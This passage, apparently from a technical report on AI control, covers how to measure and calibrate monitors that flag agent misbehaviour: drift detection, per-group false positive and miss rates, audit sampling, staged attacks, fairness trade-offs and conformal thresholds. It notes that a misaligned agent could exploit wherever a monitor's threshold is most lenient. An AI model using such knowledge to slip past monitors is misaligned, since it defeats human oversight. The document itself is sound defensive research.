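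Suppose η is 1, and the AI labels 6% of 1,500 transcripts as false alarms. People check another 100 transcripts and find nine false alarms, while the AI labels seven of the same 100 as false alarms. The estimate is 6% + 9% − 7% = 8%. The last two terms correct for the AI's tendency to overlook false alarms. People don't need to read transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, because those can't be false alarms.

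The method averages these estimates over all the steps so far and calculates a lower bound, Lₜ, for the true average. It also calculates an upper bound, U₀, for the rate under normal conditions, and the overseer chooses a tolerance, ε. The method gives a warning when:

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

If the normal rate is at most 5.5% and the tolerance is two percentage points, the warning comes when the lower bound passes 7.5%.

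An overseer who repeated an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually get a false warning, for the same reason that a monitor eventually flags a long honest task. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a lower bound that holds at every step at once. The overseer sets the chance of ever getting a false warning, which was 25% in most of their experiments. This guarantee requires correct human labels on randomly chosen cases. It holds even if the AI's labels are poor, though poor labels can delay the warning.

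In one experiment, a small language model answered questions. Each step included one answer with a human label and 15 without. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method gave a warning at about step 500. With human labels alone, the warning came at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the AI labels, the method's warning came at about step 450 on average. In a separate test on images, a method that used no human labels gave no warning.

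These experiments covered images, questions and radio signals, so the size of the benefit for a monitor of agents is uncertain. An average over the whole period also responds slowly to a recent change, and this delay could be a problem. If a monitor's false positive rate was 5% for 200 days and then jumped to 15%, the average would take another 86 days to reach 8%. Restarting the average after every known change, such as a new agent model, would shorten the delay.

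Misses are harder to track than false alarms. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour and people label one transcript at each step, they will see about one case every 1,000 steps. Developers can instead run the monitor regularly on a fixed set of simulated attacks. This would show whether the monitor had stopped recognising familiar attacks, but not whether it was missing new kinds.

An overall average can also hide drift in one kind of work. In the earlier example of coding and security work, if the false positive rate for security work doubled from 10% to 20%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. That would not trigger a warning if the tolerance were two points. Tracking security work separately would reveal the change, but people would have to label enough security transcripts to estimate the rate.

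## Measuring error rates separately for each group

A company that wants to know how often its monitor flags honest security work, or honest work in Korean, has to decide which groups to measure and find enough honest cases in each.

### Choosing groups before seeing the results

Some group will always look worst, even if the monitor's true error rates are all equal. Suppose an analyst tests 20 groups with equal true rates for a higher false positive rate, with a 5% chance of a false finding in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The risk is greater if the analyst defines the groups after seeing the alarms, because almost any handful of false alarms has something in common. The analyst should write down the groups before looking at the alarms. If a pattern turns up later, such as many false alarms in database work,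 the analyst can test it on new transcripts.

Language, kind of task, length and agent model are sensible ways to group tasks, since all of them can affect a monitor's scores. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a way to audit AI benchmarks, recommends sampling separately by domain and difficulty. If an alarm stops the agent, the transcript ends early, so a false alarm can move a long task into the group of short ones. Grouping tasks by planned length or token budget avoids this.

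The worst problems may be in combinations of these features, but many combinations have too little data to measure. Nine languages, six kinds of task and three lengths make 162 groups. Suppose that 2% of a company's 10,000 daily transcripts are in Korean, 10% are security work and 10% are long. If these features are unrelated, the company gets about two long Korean security transcripts a day.

### How many honest cases a threshold needs

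To certify a threshold is to show, with a chosen level of confidence, that its false positive rate is below a limit. For a limit a and confidence 1 − d, the number n of independent honest cases must be at least:

n ≥ log(d) / log(1 − a)

The strictest threshold a sample can support is the highest score among its honest cases. This threshold is too low to keep the false positive rate within a limit *a* only if all *n* cases miss the top-scoring share *a* of honest work, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. For a 5% limit, that probability is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 cases.

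| Limit on the false positive rate | Cases for one group | Cases per group for 20 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

The last column allows each of the 20 thresholds only a 0.25% chance of error, which gives 95% confidence that all 20 are within the limit. At two long Korean security tasks a day, 299 cases would take five months to collect and 2,995 would take about four years, by which time the company would probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor.

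Reading the transcripts also takes a long time. Certifying that 162 groups each meet a 1% limit on false positives, with 299 cases per group, would take about 8,000 hours at ten minutes a transcript. A company could skip the reading and treat all its transcripts as honest. This would do little harm at a 5% limit if misbehaviour is rare. At a 0.1% limit, however, misbehaviour in one transcript per thousand could account for most of the highest scores, and the threshold would then be much too high.

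A monitor calibrated on the minimum sample may still detect misbehaviour poorly. With 59 cases, one odd transcript can push the threshold so high that the monitor misses most misbehaviour. With 93, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score and still meet the 5% limit.

Gao had only 23 independent cases without a failure to calibrate a monitor that predicts when a web-browsing agent will fail. That was too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit on the false positive rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reported this as an abstention because a false positive rate of 0% would have looked like a success.

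### Why repeated runs count for less

Gao's test data for the browsing agent contained 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but only 28 independent cases without a failure, because the runs shared a small number of task templates. Runs of the same task usually involve the same files and similar commands, so a monitor that flags one will probably flag others.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

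effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between the results of runs of the same task. If 30 tasks are run ten times each and r is 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent ones, which is too few to certify a 5% limit. If r is unknown, it is safest to count tasks instead of runs.

The same task can also appear in both the training and test data. In the benchmark that Gao used for predicting refusals, 207 of the 969 test requests were also in the training set. When Gao checked the other 762 separately, the activation monitor's detection rate at the 5% setting was 70.7%, compared with 71.9% on the full test set, so the overlap made little difference in this case.

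### Intervals for small groups

In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the text-based monitor's false positive rate of 14.3% for Slack tasks represents two false alarms in 14 cases. The usual textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from −4% to 33%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

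Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Slack, the interval runs from 4% to 40%. For the other 61 cases, which produced no false alarms, it runs from 0% to 6%. Both results are compatible with a true rate of 5% everywhere.

If a monitor flags none of n honest cases, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of 3/n on its false positive rate. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 20 Korean security tasks could therefore have a rate as high as about 15% on such tasks.

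### Borrowing from other groups

Partial pooling gives a small group an estimate between its own rate and the rate in similar groups:

estimate = (k + w × q) / (n + w)

To estimate a small group's false positive rate, we can combine its own data with the rate in similar groups, using the formula (k + wq) / (n + w). Here k is the number of the group's n honest cases that the monitor flags, q is the rate in the similar groups, and w is the number of cases that q counts for. Suppose the monitor flags 4 of 20 honest Korean security tasks, or 20%, and 10% of honest security tasks in other languages. If w is 80, the estimate is 12 out of 100, or 12%. If the monitor had flagged 80 of 400 honest Korean tasks, the estimate would be about 18%, because the formula gives more weight to a group's own data when the group is larger.

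Analysts normally choose w by measuring how much the groups differ beyond what chance would produce. The more they differ, the smaller w should be. The estimate also depends on which groups the analyst treats as similar. If the analyst borrowed from all of the company's work, which has an average rate of 1.45%, the estimate for the 20 Korean tasks would fall to about 5%.

To estimate false positive rates for combinations of features, an analyst can use a regression in which each feature multiplies the odds of a false alarm. Suppose the monitor flags 10% of benign short security tasks in English, or odds of 1 to 9. If being in Korean doubles the odds and having a long transcript multiplies them by 1.5, the odds for benign long security tasks in Korean are 1 to 3, or a rate of 25%. The analyst can make this estimate before collecting any such tasks and update it as real cases come in.

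Pooled estimates are most misleading when a small group really is unusual. If the monitor flagged 12 of the 20 Korean tasks, the pooled estimate would be 20%, even though the Wilson interval for the group's own data would run from 39% to 78%. So a company should publish the raw counts next to any pooled estimate, and it shouldn't use the pooled estimate to certify a threshold.

### Looking for misses among unflagged transcripts

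In the earlier example of coding and security work, the monitor raises 153 alarms a day on 10,000 transcripts, and 8 of them are real. A team that reviews every alarm learns the precision exactly and the false positive rate almost exactly. But it doesn't learn how many of the 9,847 transcripts without an alarm contain misbehaviour, so the detection rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1% (if all of them do) to 100% (if none do).

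A random sample of the unflagged transcripts narrows this range. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 0.1% of unflagged transcripts. At that rate the monitor misses at most ten cases a day, so it detects at least about 45% of misbehaviour. The reading would take 500 hours, and this lower bound is still well below the true figure in the example, which is 80%.

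The sample must be larger if reviewers miss some problems. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated that ruling out a problem rate above 5% takes about 75 transcripts if human graders catch 80% of problems, and about 120 if an AI grader catches half.

Their AI scanners looked for flaws in benchmarks, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. The team sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. Weighting can change the estimated detection rate substantially. Suppose a monitor flags 100 transcripts and passes 900, and reviewers read 25 from each set. They find 15 real problems among the flagged transcripts and one among the unflagged ones. Without weights, the detection rate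 appears to be 15 out of 16, or 94%. But each flagged transcript they read represents 4, and each unflagged one represents 36, so the weighted estimate is 60 out of 96, or 63%.

Even with this design, Mohl and colleagues got wide intervals. After human checks of 167 of 895 transcripts, they estimated that GPT-5.4 detected 74% of tool failures, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The average false positive rate also hid a large difference between groups. When looking for leaked answers, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 16% of transcripts overall, but the scanners wrongly flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench tests hacking, so agents are supposed to look for out-of-bounds information.

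Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring a usable detection rate takes about 100 confirmed problems. To find that many, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a problem, or about 100,000 if one in 1,000 does. They would have to repeat this for every group. Random audits can therefore set an upper limit on misses but can seldom measure how a monitor's detection rate differs between groups. OpenAI audits current internal traffic but, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

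### Dividing the sample among groups

Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of audits so that the estimate for all groups together is as precise as possible. Each group's share depends on its size and on how much its cases vary:

n_g = B × W_g × S_g / Σ (W × S)

- B is the total number of audits.
- W_g is group g's share of the transcripts.
- S_g is the standard deviation within the group, √(p_g(1 − p_g)), where p_g is the share of its transcripts that contain misbehaviour.
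- Σ adds up W × S over all groups.

Suppose 90% of unflagged transcripts are coding, with misbehaviour in 0.1%, and 10% are security work, with misbehaviour in 2%. The standard deviations are 0.032 and 0.14 respectively. Of 1,000 audits, Neyman allocation assigns 670 to coding and 330 to security, whereas allocation in proportion to group size assigns 900 and 100. With proportional allocation, the company would need about 1,590 audits to reach the same precision.

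The gain can be much smaller. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 audits, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got an equal number, 2.5 when audits were divided in proportion to group size, and 2.4 with Neyman allocation.

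Nobody knows the true values of S in advance, so Choi and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases per group. They add half a case to each count so that a group with no errors in its pilot isn't assumed to have an error rate of zero. *Who Is the Regression About* (2026), which audits AI labels on job postings, uses 30% of its audit as a pilot. Quadrupling that audit from 300 postings to 1,200 roughly halved the standard deviation of one estimate, from 0.082 to 0.040.

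A simple average of the pilot and the later sample can be biased. If a group's pilot happens to contain no misbehaviour, the group will get few further audits, so the pilot result will still count heavily in the average. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding the number of cases found in the pilot to an estimate for the rest of the group. If a group has 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers find no cases in a pilot of 10 and one in a second sample of 50, the estimated total is 0 + 990 × 1/50, or about 20. *CleanScore* adds that auditors must set the allocation of later audits from pilot data and not adjust it to the final results.

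Neyman allocation is designed to estimate the overall average, so it gives small groups few audits. If Korean security tasks were 0.2% of the transcripts in the example, they would get about 7 of the 1,000 audits. A company that wants to compare groups should first give each one a minimum number of audits and then use Neyman allocation for the rest.

### Errors and disputes in the labels

Rare misbehaviour makes even careful reviewers unreliable as a measuring instrument. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of misbehaviour and mistake 1% of honest transcripts for it. If 0.1% of unflagged transcripts contain misbehaviour, the reviewers will report about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Choi and colleagues give a correction:

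true share = (reported share − e) / (s − e)

Here s is the share of misbehaviour that reviewers recognise, and e is the share of honest cases they mistake for it. The correction recovers the true rate of 0.1% if the company knows that e is 1%. If the company believes that e is 0.8%, it will calculate 0.3%, which is three times the true rate. Having a second reviewer check every reported case is usually a better safeguard. This removes many of the mistaken reports, but it does not catch misbehaviour that the first reviewer missed.

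Reviewers should also judge a transcript before they see the monitor's verdict. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made them agree with it more often.

Some transcripts have no clear correct label. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the best available evidence of intentional misalignment is a human label, and that the category is least clear in the cases where a classifier fails. Mohl and colleagues had graders score transcripts from 0 to 3 and discuss ambiguous cases until they agreed. The scanners often rated those cases higher than people did, so some apparent false positives were disagreements about where to set the threshold.

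A company can show how much disputed labels matter by calculating each group's false positive rate with and without counting the disputed transcripts as honest. If a monitor flags 90 of 1,000 transcripts in a group, and reviewers call 60 of them honest and 30 disputed, the rate is about 9% with the disputed transcripts and 6% without them. The gap could be wider in a language that few reviewers read well. The monitor might then appear to perform worse for that group when the real difference is in the labels.

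Staged attacks avoid the problem of finding rare misbehaviour, because the testers insert it themselves. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors by inserting failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, into real coding sessions. A company could insert the same failure into sessions from each group and compare detection rates.

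A real misaligned agent may act differently from the staged attacks used to measure the miss rate. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) warns that the choice of staged attacks can distort that measurement. Comparisons between groups are somewhat more reliable than the rates themselves, provided that the attacks are equally realistic in every group. An awkwardly translated attack, for example, might be easier to catch than a real one in the same language.

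### What developers publish

GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring, and it concludes that outsiders cannot judge from this how well the monitoring works. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It recommends that companies:

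- report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- report the share of staged attacks that reach a human reviewer
- report the share of those attacks that the reviewer then escalates
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make staged attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about.

Each stage can miss attacks. If a monitor flags 90% of them, later filters keep half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see, only 36% of the attacks lead to action. GovAI's list would reveal these losses, but it doesn't include false positive rates, and it includes separate figures only for coverage.

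Monitoring coverage affects any comparison between groups, because unmonitored work produces no false alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed everything outside Claude Code, as well as all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic is unmonitored, but that share could still include all of one rare kind of work.

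Independent evaluators who work inside a company could check such details. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims for them to test, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect an agent operating there without authorisation, and that the monitors can be trusted. Evaluators would learn more about detection if they tested that claim separately for each language and kind of work.

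The EU already requires something similar of large online platforms. Article 42 of its Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy, broken down by each official language of the member states, and to report how many human moderators they have for each language. The Act doesn't cover a company's monitoring of its own agents. It also doesn't define the accuracy indicators, so a platform could publish a figure that counts wrongly removed posts but not harmful posts its system missed.

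A table for agent monitors would need kinds of task as well as languages, and both types of error. It might look like this, with invented figures:

| Group | Independent honest tasks | False positive rate (95% interval) | Unflagged transcripts audited | Misbehaviour found in audit | Staged attacks that reached a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, English | 3,000 | 0.5% (0.3% to 0.8%) | 3,000 | 1 | 160 of 200 |
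| Security, English | 300 | 10% (7% to 14%) | 900 | 2 | 66 of 100 |
| Security, Korean | 20 | 15% (5% to 36%) | 60 | 0 | 9 of 20 |

These figures would show that the monitor flags honest security work more often than honest coding, but not that it does worse in Korean than in English. The company should also report the threshold, the dates, and the versions of the agent and monitor. For a group with few cases, it should give the counts and leave the rate blank, because readers could mistake a rate of zero for evidence that the monitor works well.

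## One threshold for all cases or one for each group

A table of separate error rates can show that a monitor flags honest security work twenty times as often as honest coding. A higher threshold for security work may help, depending on why that work gets high scores.

### A shifted scale or a weaker monitor

Suppose a monitor's scores for honest work follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 1 in group B. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest work in A and 9.2% in B. Raising B's threshold to 3.33 lowers its false positive rate to 1%.

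The effect on detection depends on what scores the monitor gives to misbehaviour. In group A, these scores centre on 3, so the monitor detects 75% of misbehaviour at the threshold of 2.33. The table shows two possibilities for group B.

| Centre of misbehaviour scores in B | Threshold for B | False positive rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.33 | 9.2% | 95% |
| 4 | 3.33 | 1% | 75% |
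| 3 | 2.33 | 9.2% | 75% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 1% | 37% |

If scores for misbehaviour in B centre on 4, the monitor scores everything in B one point higher than in A. Raising the threshold for B by one point then gives it the same error rates as A. Detection in B falls from 95% to 75%, the same rate as in A.

If misbehaviour scores centre on 3 in both groups, the groups differ only in that honest work scores higher in B. The monitor is then worse at telling honest work from misbehaviour in B, and the new threshold halves detection there. Only a better monitor could reduce both false positives and missed misbehaviour.

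A company can find out which problem it has by comparing the groups' detection rates at the same false positive rate, using equally realistic staged attacks. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates against each other at every threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call two groups' curves "matching" if they trace the same line, even if the groups reach the same point at different thresholds. The curves match if the only problem is a shifted scale, but if the monitor is weaker on one group, that group's curve is lower. HaloGuard's high rates of both errors in Hindi suggest that its curve for Hindi would be lower.

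A company could also keep one threshold and make it strict enough for the group with the highest false positive rate. Gao distinguishes this from a limit on the average rate, which one group can exceed by a wide margin. In the example, group B would require a threshold of 3.33. Using that threshold for everyone would flag only 0.04% of honest work in group A, but it would cut detection in A from 75% to 37%.

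### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The costs of the two errors give a more principled way to choose a threshold. Let q be the probability that a particular case is misbehaviour, c the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss from a miss. Escalating the case has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, because it wastes c if the case is honest. Letting it pass has an expected cost of q × L. Escalation is therefore cheaper when:

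q × L > (1 − q) × c, which means q > c / (c + L)

If a miss is 83 times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should escalate any case whose probability of being dishonest is above 1/84, or about 1.2%. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a more general rule that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. For example, if a review causes a loss of c whether or not the case is honest, and a miss causes a loss of L, the threshold becomes c/L, which is almost the same when misses are much worse than false alarms.

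A monitor's score is usually not a probability. Converting it requires the base rate b and the ratio R, which is how much more common that exact score is among misbehaviour than among honest work:

q / (1 − q) = R × b / (1 − b)

For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on h for honest work and m for misbehaviour, a score of s has:

R = exp( (m − h) × (s − (m + h)/2) )

In group A, a score of 2.33 has a ratio of about 12. If one case in 1,000 is misbehaviour, a case with that score has about a 1.2% chance of being misbehaviour. The right threshold is therefore 2.33 when a miss is 83 times as bad as a false alarm. The next table uses the same weighting for group B.

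| Monitor and base rate | Best threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, 0.1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Group B, shifted scale, 0.1% | 3.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Group B, shifted scale, 1% | 2.56 | 5.9% | 93% |
| Group B, weaker monitor, 0.1% | 3.24 | 1.2% | 40% |
| Group B, weaker monitor, 1% | 2.09 | 14% | 82% |

If misbehaviour is equally common in both groups, the rule sets a higher threshold for B even if the monitor is weaker there and would miss 60% of misbehaviour. A score of 2.33 in B only about doubles the odds of misbehaviour, which isn't enough to justify a review. The higher threshold nearly halves the total loss from errors in B, but leaves it about twice as high as in A.

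If misbehaviour is ten times as common in B, the best threshold for the weaker monitor is below the original 2.33, and at that threshold it flags 14% of honest work. So a high false positive rate in one group is not necessarily a mistake, since it may result from lowering the threshold where misbehaviour is more common.

### Why the rates can't all be equal

People on different sides of a dispute about a monitor could each point to a rate that ought to be the same in every group: the false positive rate, the detection rate or the precision. In general, groups with different base rates can't share all three. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves this with an identity that, in the notation used earlier, is:

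f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × d

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule given earlier, solved for f.

Now suppose two groups have the same f, d and p, all of them above zero, with p below 1. Rearranging the identity gives:

b / (1 − b) = f × p / ( d × (1 − p) )

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. If the base rates differ, at least one of the three rates must differ. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a monitor that never flags honest work and so has a precision of 100% in every group.

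Suppose a monitor detects 75% of misbehaviour and flags 1% of honest work in each of two groups, where the base rates of misbehaviour are 0.1% and 1%. Its precision is 7% in the first group and 43% in the second. To lower the second figure to 7% without changing detection, the monitor would have to flag about 10% of that group's honest work, which nobody would want.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. In the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these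 rates differed, a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

### Equal error rates or one probability threshold

Hardt and colleagues argue for equal error rates. Their main standard, equalised odds, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same detection rate. This shifts the burden of poor predictions from the group that the system predicts badly to the decision maker. If a company is not allowed to flag honest Korean work more often than honest English work, it must either improve its monitor for Korean or accept more misses, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

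Full equality has a serious drawback for monitors, because the group where the monitor performs worst limits its performance in every group. Suppose the monitor is weaker in B and detects 37% of misbehaviour there at a false positive rate of 1%. Equalised odds then requires the same rates in A. The company could achieve them by lowering A's threshold to 2 and discarding 56% of A's alarms at random, but it would lose correct warnings in A without any benefit to B.

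Hardt and colleagues also propose a looser standard, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a monitor, the equivalent of these borrowers is honest work, so the standard requires equal false positive rates but allows detection rates to differ. A fixed threshold for each group is enough to meet it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer one probability threshold for everyone because it treats equally risky cases alike. In their example, which uses the Broward County data, they suppose that the best threshold for detaining a defendant is a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalising false positive rates would then require a threshold of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. A defendant from the first group with a 20% risk would stay in jail, while a defendant from the second with a 30% risk would go free.

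Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that a false positive rate can fall without making anyone better off. Suppose a monitor raises 100 false alarms on 1,000 honest security tasks, and the company then assigns its security agents another 1,000 easy tasks that never set off an alarm. The false positive rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the same 100 alarms still interrupt engineers' work. Making predictions worse can have a similar effect. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for black defendants, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the estimates were barely better than guesses, with an AUROC of 0.57 instead of 0.76.

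Even perfect forecasts can produce unequal error rates. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the weather. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, and nobody could have known in advance which days in the first city would be dry. If the forecaster warned of rain whenever the chance was above 50%, there would be false alarms on both dry days in the first city and on none of the eight dry days in the second.

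The argument for one probability threshold is strong for monitors, because they exist to prevent harm and the agents have little claim to equal treatment. But it depends on the overseer knowing the probabilities. Misbehaviour is so rare that audits can often put only an upper limit on a group's base rate. For the weaker monitor in the example, if the base rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%, the best false positive rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 14%. Past base rates may also be a poor guide to how a misaligned agent will behave, since it would have reason to act wherever the threshold was most lenient.

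Biased labels, like those that led toxicity classifiers to flag African American English, would also distort the estimated probabilities, and checking the probabilities against the same labels would not reveal the distortion. False positive rates depend on labels too, but a company can measure them even if it has found no misbehaviour.

Setting the same false positive limit for every group is a sensible starting point when a company has no good evidence that its groups differ in base rates or in the consequences of errors. It protects people in unusual jobs from repeated interruptions, and the company can check whether the limit is met with the data it has. The company should then measure detection in each group at that limit. If detection is much lower in one group, the company should improve the monitor rather than worsen detection in the other groups.

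Differences in stakes are a good reason to depart from an equal limit. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept different thresholds when errors do more harm in some cases than in others. A miss might do ten times as much harm with an agent that can change a live payment system as with one in a test environment. The cost rule would then lower the probability threshold for the first agent from about 1.2% to 0.12%, even if both agents did the same kind of work.

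A developer can't tell from error rates alone whether a monitor is treating a group unfairly. Hardt and colleagues show this by constructing two situations with identical statistics. The same could happen with monitors. One monitor might raise the score of every security task simply because it is security work. Another might raise the score of tasks with access to passwords, which makes misbehaviour more likely and is more common in security work. The groups, scores and outcomes could look the same in both cases, so the developer has to examine what the monitor reacts to.

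### Conformal thresholds for each group

Real scores rarely follow bell curves. Conformal calibration does not require them to, because it sets a threshold from the ranks of past scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each group separately. A group can depend on a case's true label as well as its features, so one group could be "honest security tasks".

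The developer sorts the scores of the group's n honest calibration cases from lowest to highest. For a false positive limit of a, the threshold is the score at position k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

The monitor flags only scores above the threshold. With 99 honest tasks and a 5% limit on false positives, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of their scores. If a new honest task comes from the same conditions as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false positive is at most 5%.

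The "+ 1" accounts for the new case, and it matters in small groups. *KMM-CP* (2026) gives a formula for the group threshold without it. With ten honest cases and a limit of 10%, that formula would set the threshold at the ninth-lowest score, and the chance of a false alarm could be 2 in 11, or 18%. Adding the "+ 1" moves the threshold to the highest score and lowers that chance to 1 in 11, or 9%.

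This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Schirmer and colleagues compare it with the stronger guarantee needed to certify a threshold, one that holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee needs only 19 honest cases, compared with 59 for 95% confidence. But with 19 cases, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5%. A company that calibrated 20 groups this way could expect seven or eight of them to exceed the limit.

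Huang and colleagues used the average guarantee, without separate groups, for monitors that predict whether an agent will fail. On the customer service benchmark, all six versions exceeded the 10% limit, with average false positive rates between 10.8% and 13.1%. All six were calibrated on the same 718 successful runs, so an unlucky sample could have pushed their rates in the same direction.

Separate thresholds keep the overall false positive rate steady when the mix of work changes. In the bell-curve example, suppose 90% of honest work is in A and 10% is in B. A single threshold of 2.59 flags 1% of honest work overall, with rates of 0.5% in A and 5.6% in B. If B grows to half of the honest work, the overall rate rises to 3%. With separate thresholds of 2.33 for A and 3.33 for B, it stays at 1%. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a guarantee for this kind of shift, in which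 the groups' shares change but the cases within each group do not.

A change within a group breaks the guarantee. If a new agent model raised honest scores in B by half a point, the false positive rate there would rise from 1% to 3.4%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to some other shifts, but only if the chosen groups capture how the new cases differ from the old ones. Grouping tasks by language would not protect a company against a new kind of coding tool.

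Mondrian calibration also requires each case to belong to exactly one group, but a long Korean security transcript belongs to three. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) allows overlapping groups. Its threshold can be a sum of adjustments, for instance one for Korean, one for security work and one for length. The method guarantees the average rate for all Korean tasks and for all security tasks, but not for Korean security tasks unless the developer lists them as a group too.

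*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) explains that extending the guarantee to every possible case is provably impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. A security team with a 5% limit on false positives could still include one engineer whose unusual but honest tasks set off an alarm every time.

### Multicalibration

The cost rule works only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate within each group. Suppose a monitor gives each of 10,000 transcripts a 2% probability of misbehaviour, and 200 of them contain it. The monitor is calibrated across these transcripts as a whole. But if 2,000 of them are security work with 120 cases of misbehaviour, and 8,000 are coding with 80, the true rates are 6% and 1%. With an escalation threshold of 1.2%, the overseer should review only the security transcripts, but the monitor's 2% estimate would send both groups to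 review.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define multicalibration to rule this out. For a list of groups and a tolerance α, the following must hold for every group S and every predicted probability v, apart from a small fraction of cases:

| v − average true probability among cases in S with prediction v | ≤ α

The groups can overlap, so the list could include Korean tasks, security tasks and Korean security tasks. To achieve multicalibration, the developer looks for a group and a prediction level where the average is wrong, corrects those predictions, and repeats until no error exceeds α. The method can start from an existing monitor's predictions without increasing their squared error.

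Adding groups to the list is cheap, but small groups are expensive. The simplest upper bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give for the number of labelled cases is proportional to:

log(number of groups) / (α⁶ × γ⁶)

Here γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Halving γ multiplies this bound by 64. The paper then improves the bound, but very small groups remain a problem for any method that has to learn from examples.

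Rare misbehaviour is a bigger obstacle. If the tolerance α is one percentage point and every group's base rate is below 1%, a monitor that predicts 0.1% for every case is multicalibrated, but it never raises an alarm because the escalation threshold is 1.2%. The tolerance has to be well below that threshold, and checking that a monitor meets it requires many confirmed cases of misbehaviour in each group. Staged attacks can't replace those cases, because the testers decide how many to stage.

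Conformal calibration and multicalibration also fail under different changes. If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer, as in the earlier example of a fixed fault, a multicalibrated monitor's predicted probabilities will be too high. Conformal thresholds will still keep false positives within their limits, because the thresholds depend only on honest work. Conformal limits are therefore the more realistic choice for most companies at present. Multicalibration is better suited to common, easily confirmed problems, such as an agent breaking a minor rule, than to rare attempts at sabotage.

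### Monitors with only a few scores

All of these methods assume that the developer can move the threshold by small amounts. But many language-model monitors give coarse scores, so the false positive rate changes in jumps.

The monitor in the earlier example gives its top score to 8% of honest security transcripts. The developer could still meet a 5% false positive limit by escalating a random five in eight of the top-scoring cases, much as Hardt and colleagues mix two thresholds, but this would also discard three-eighths of the true alarms.

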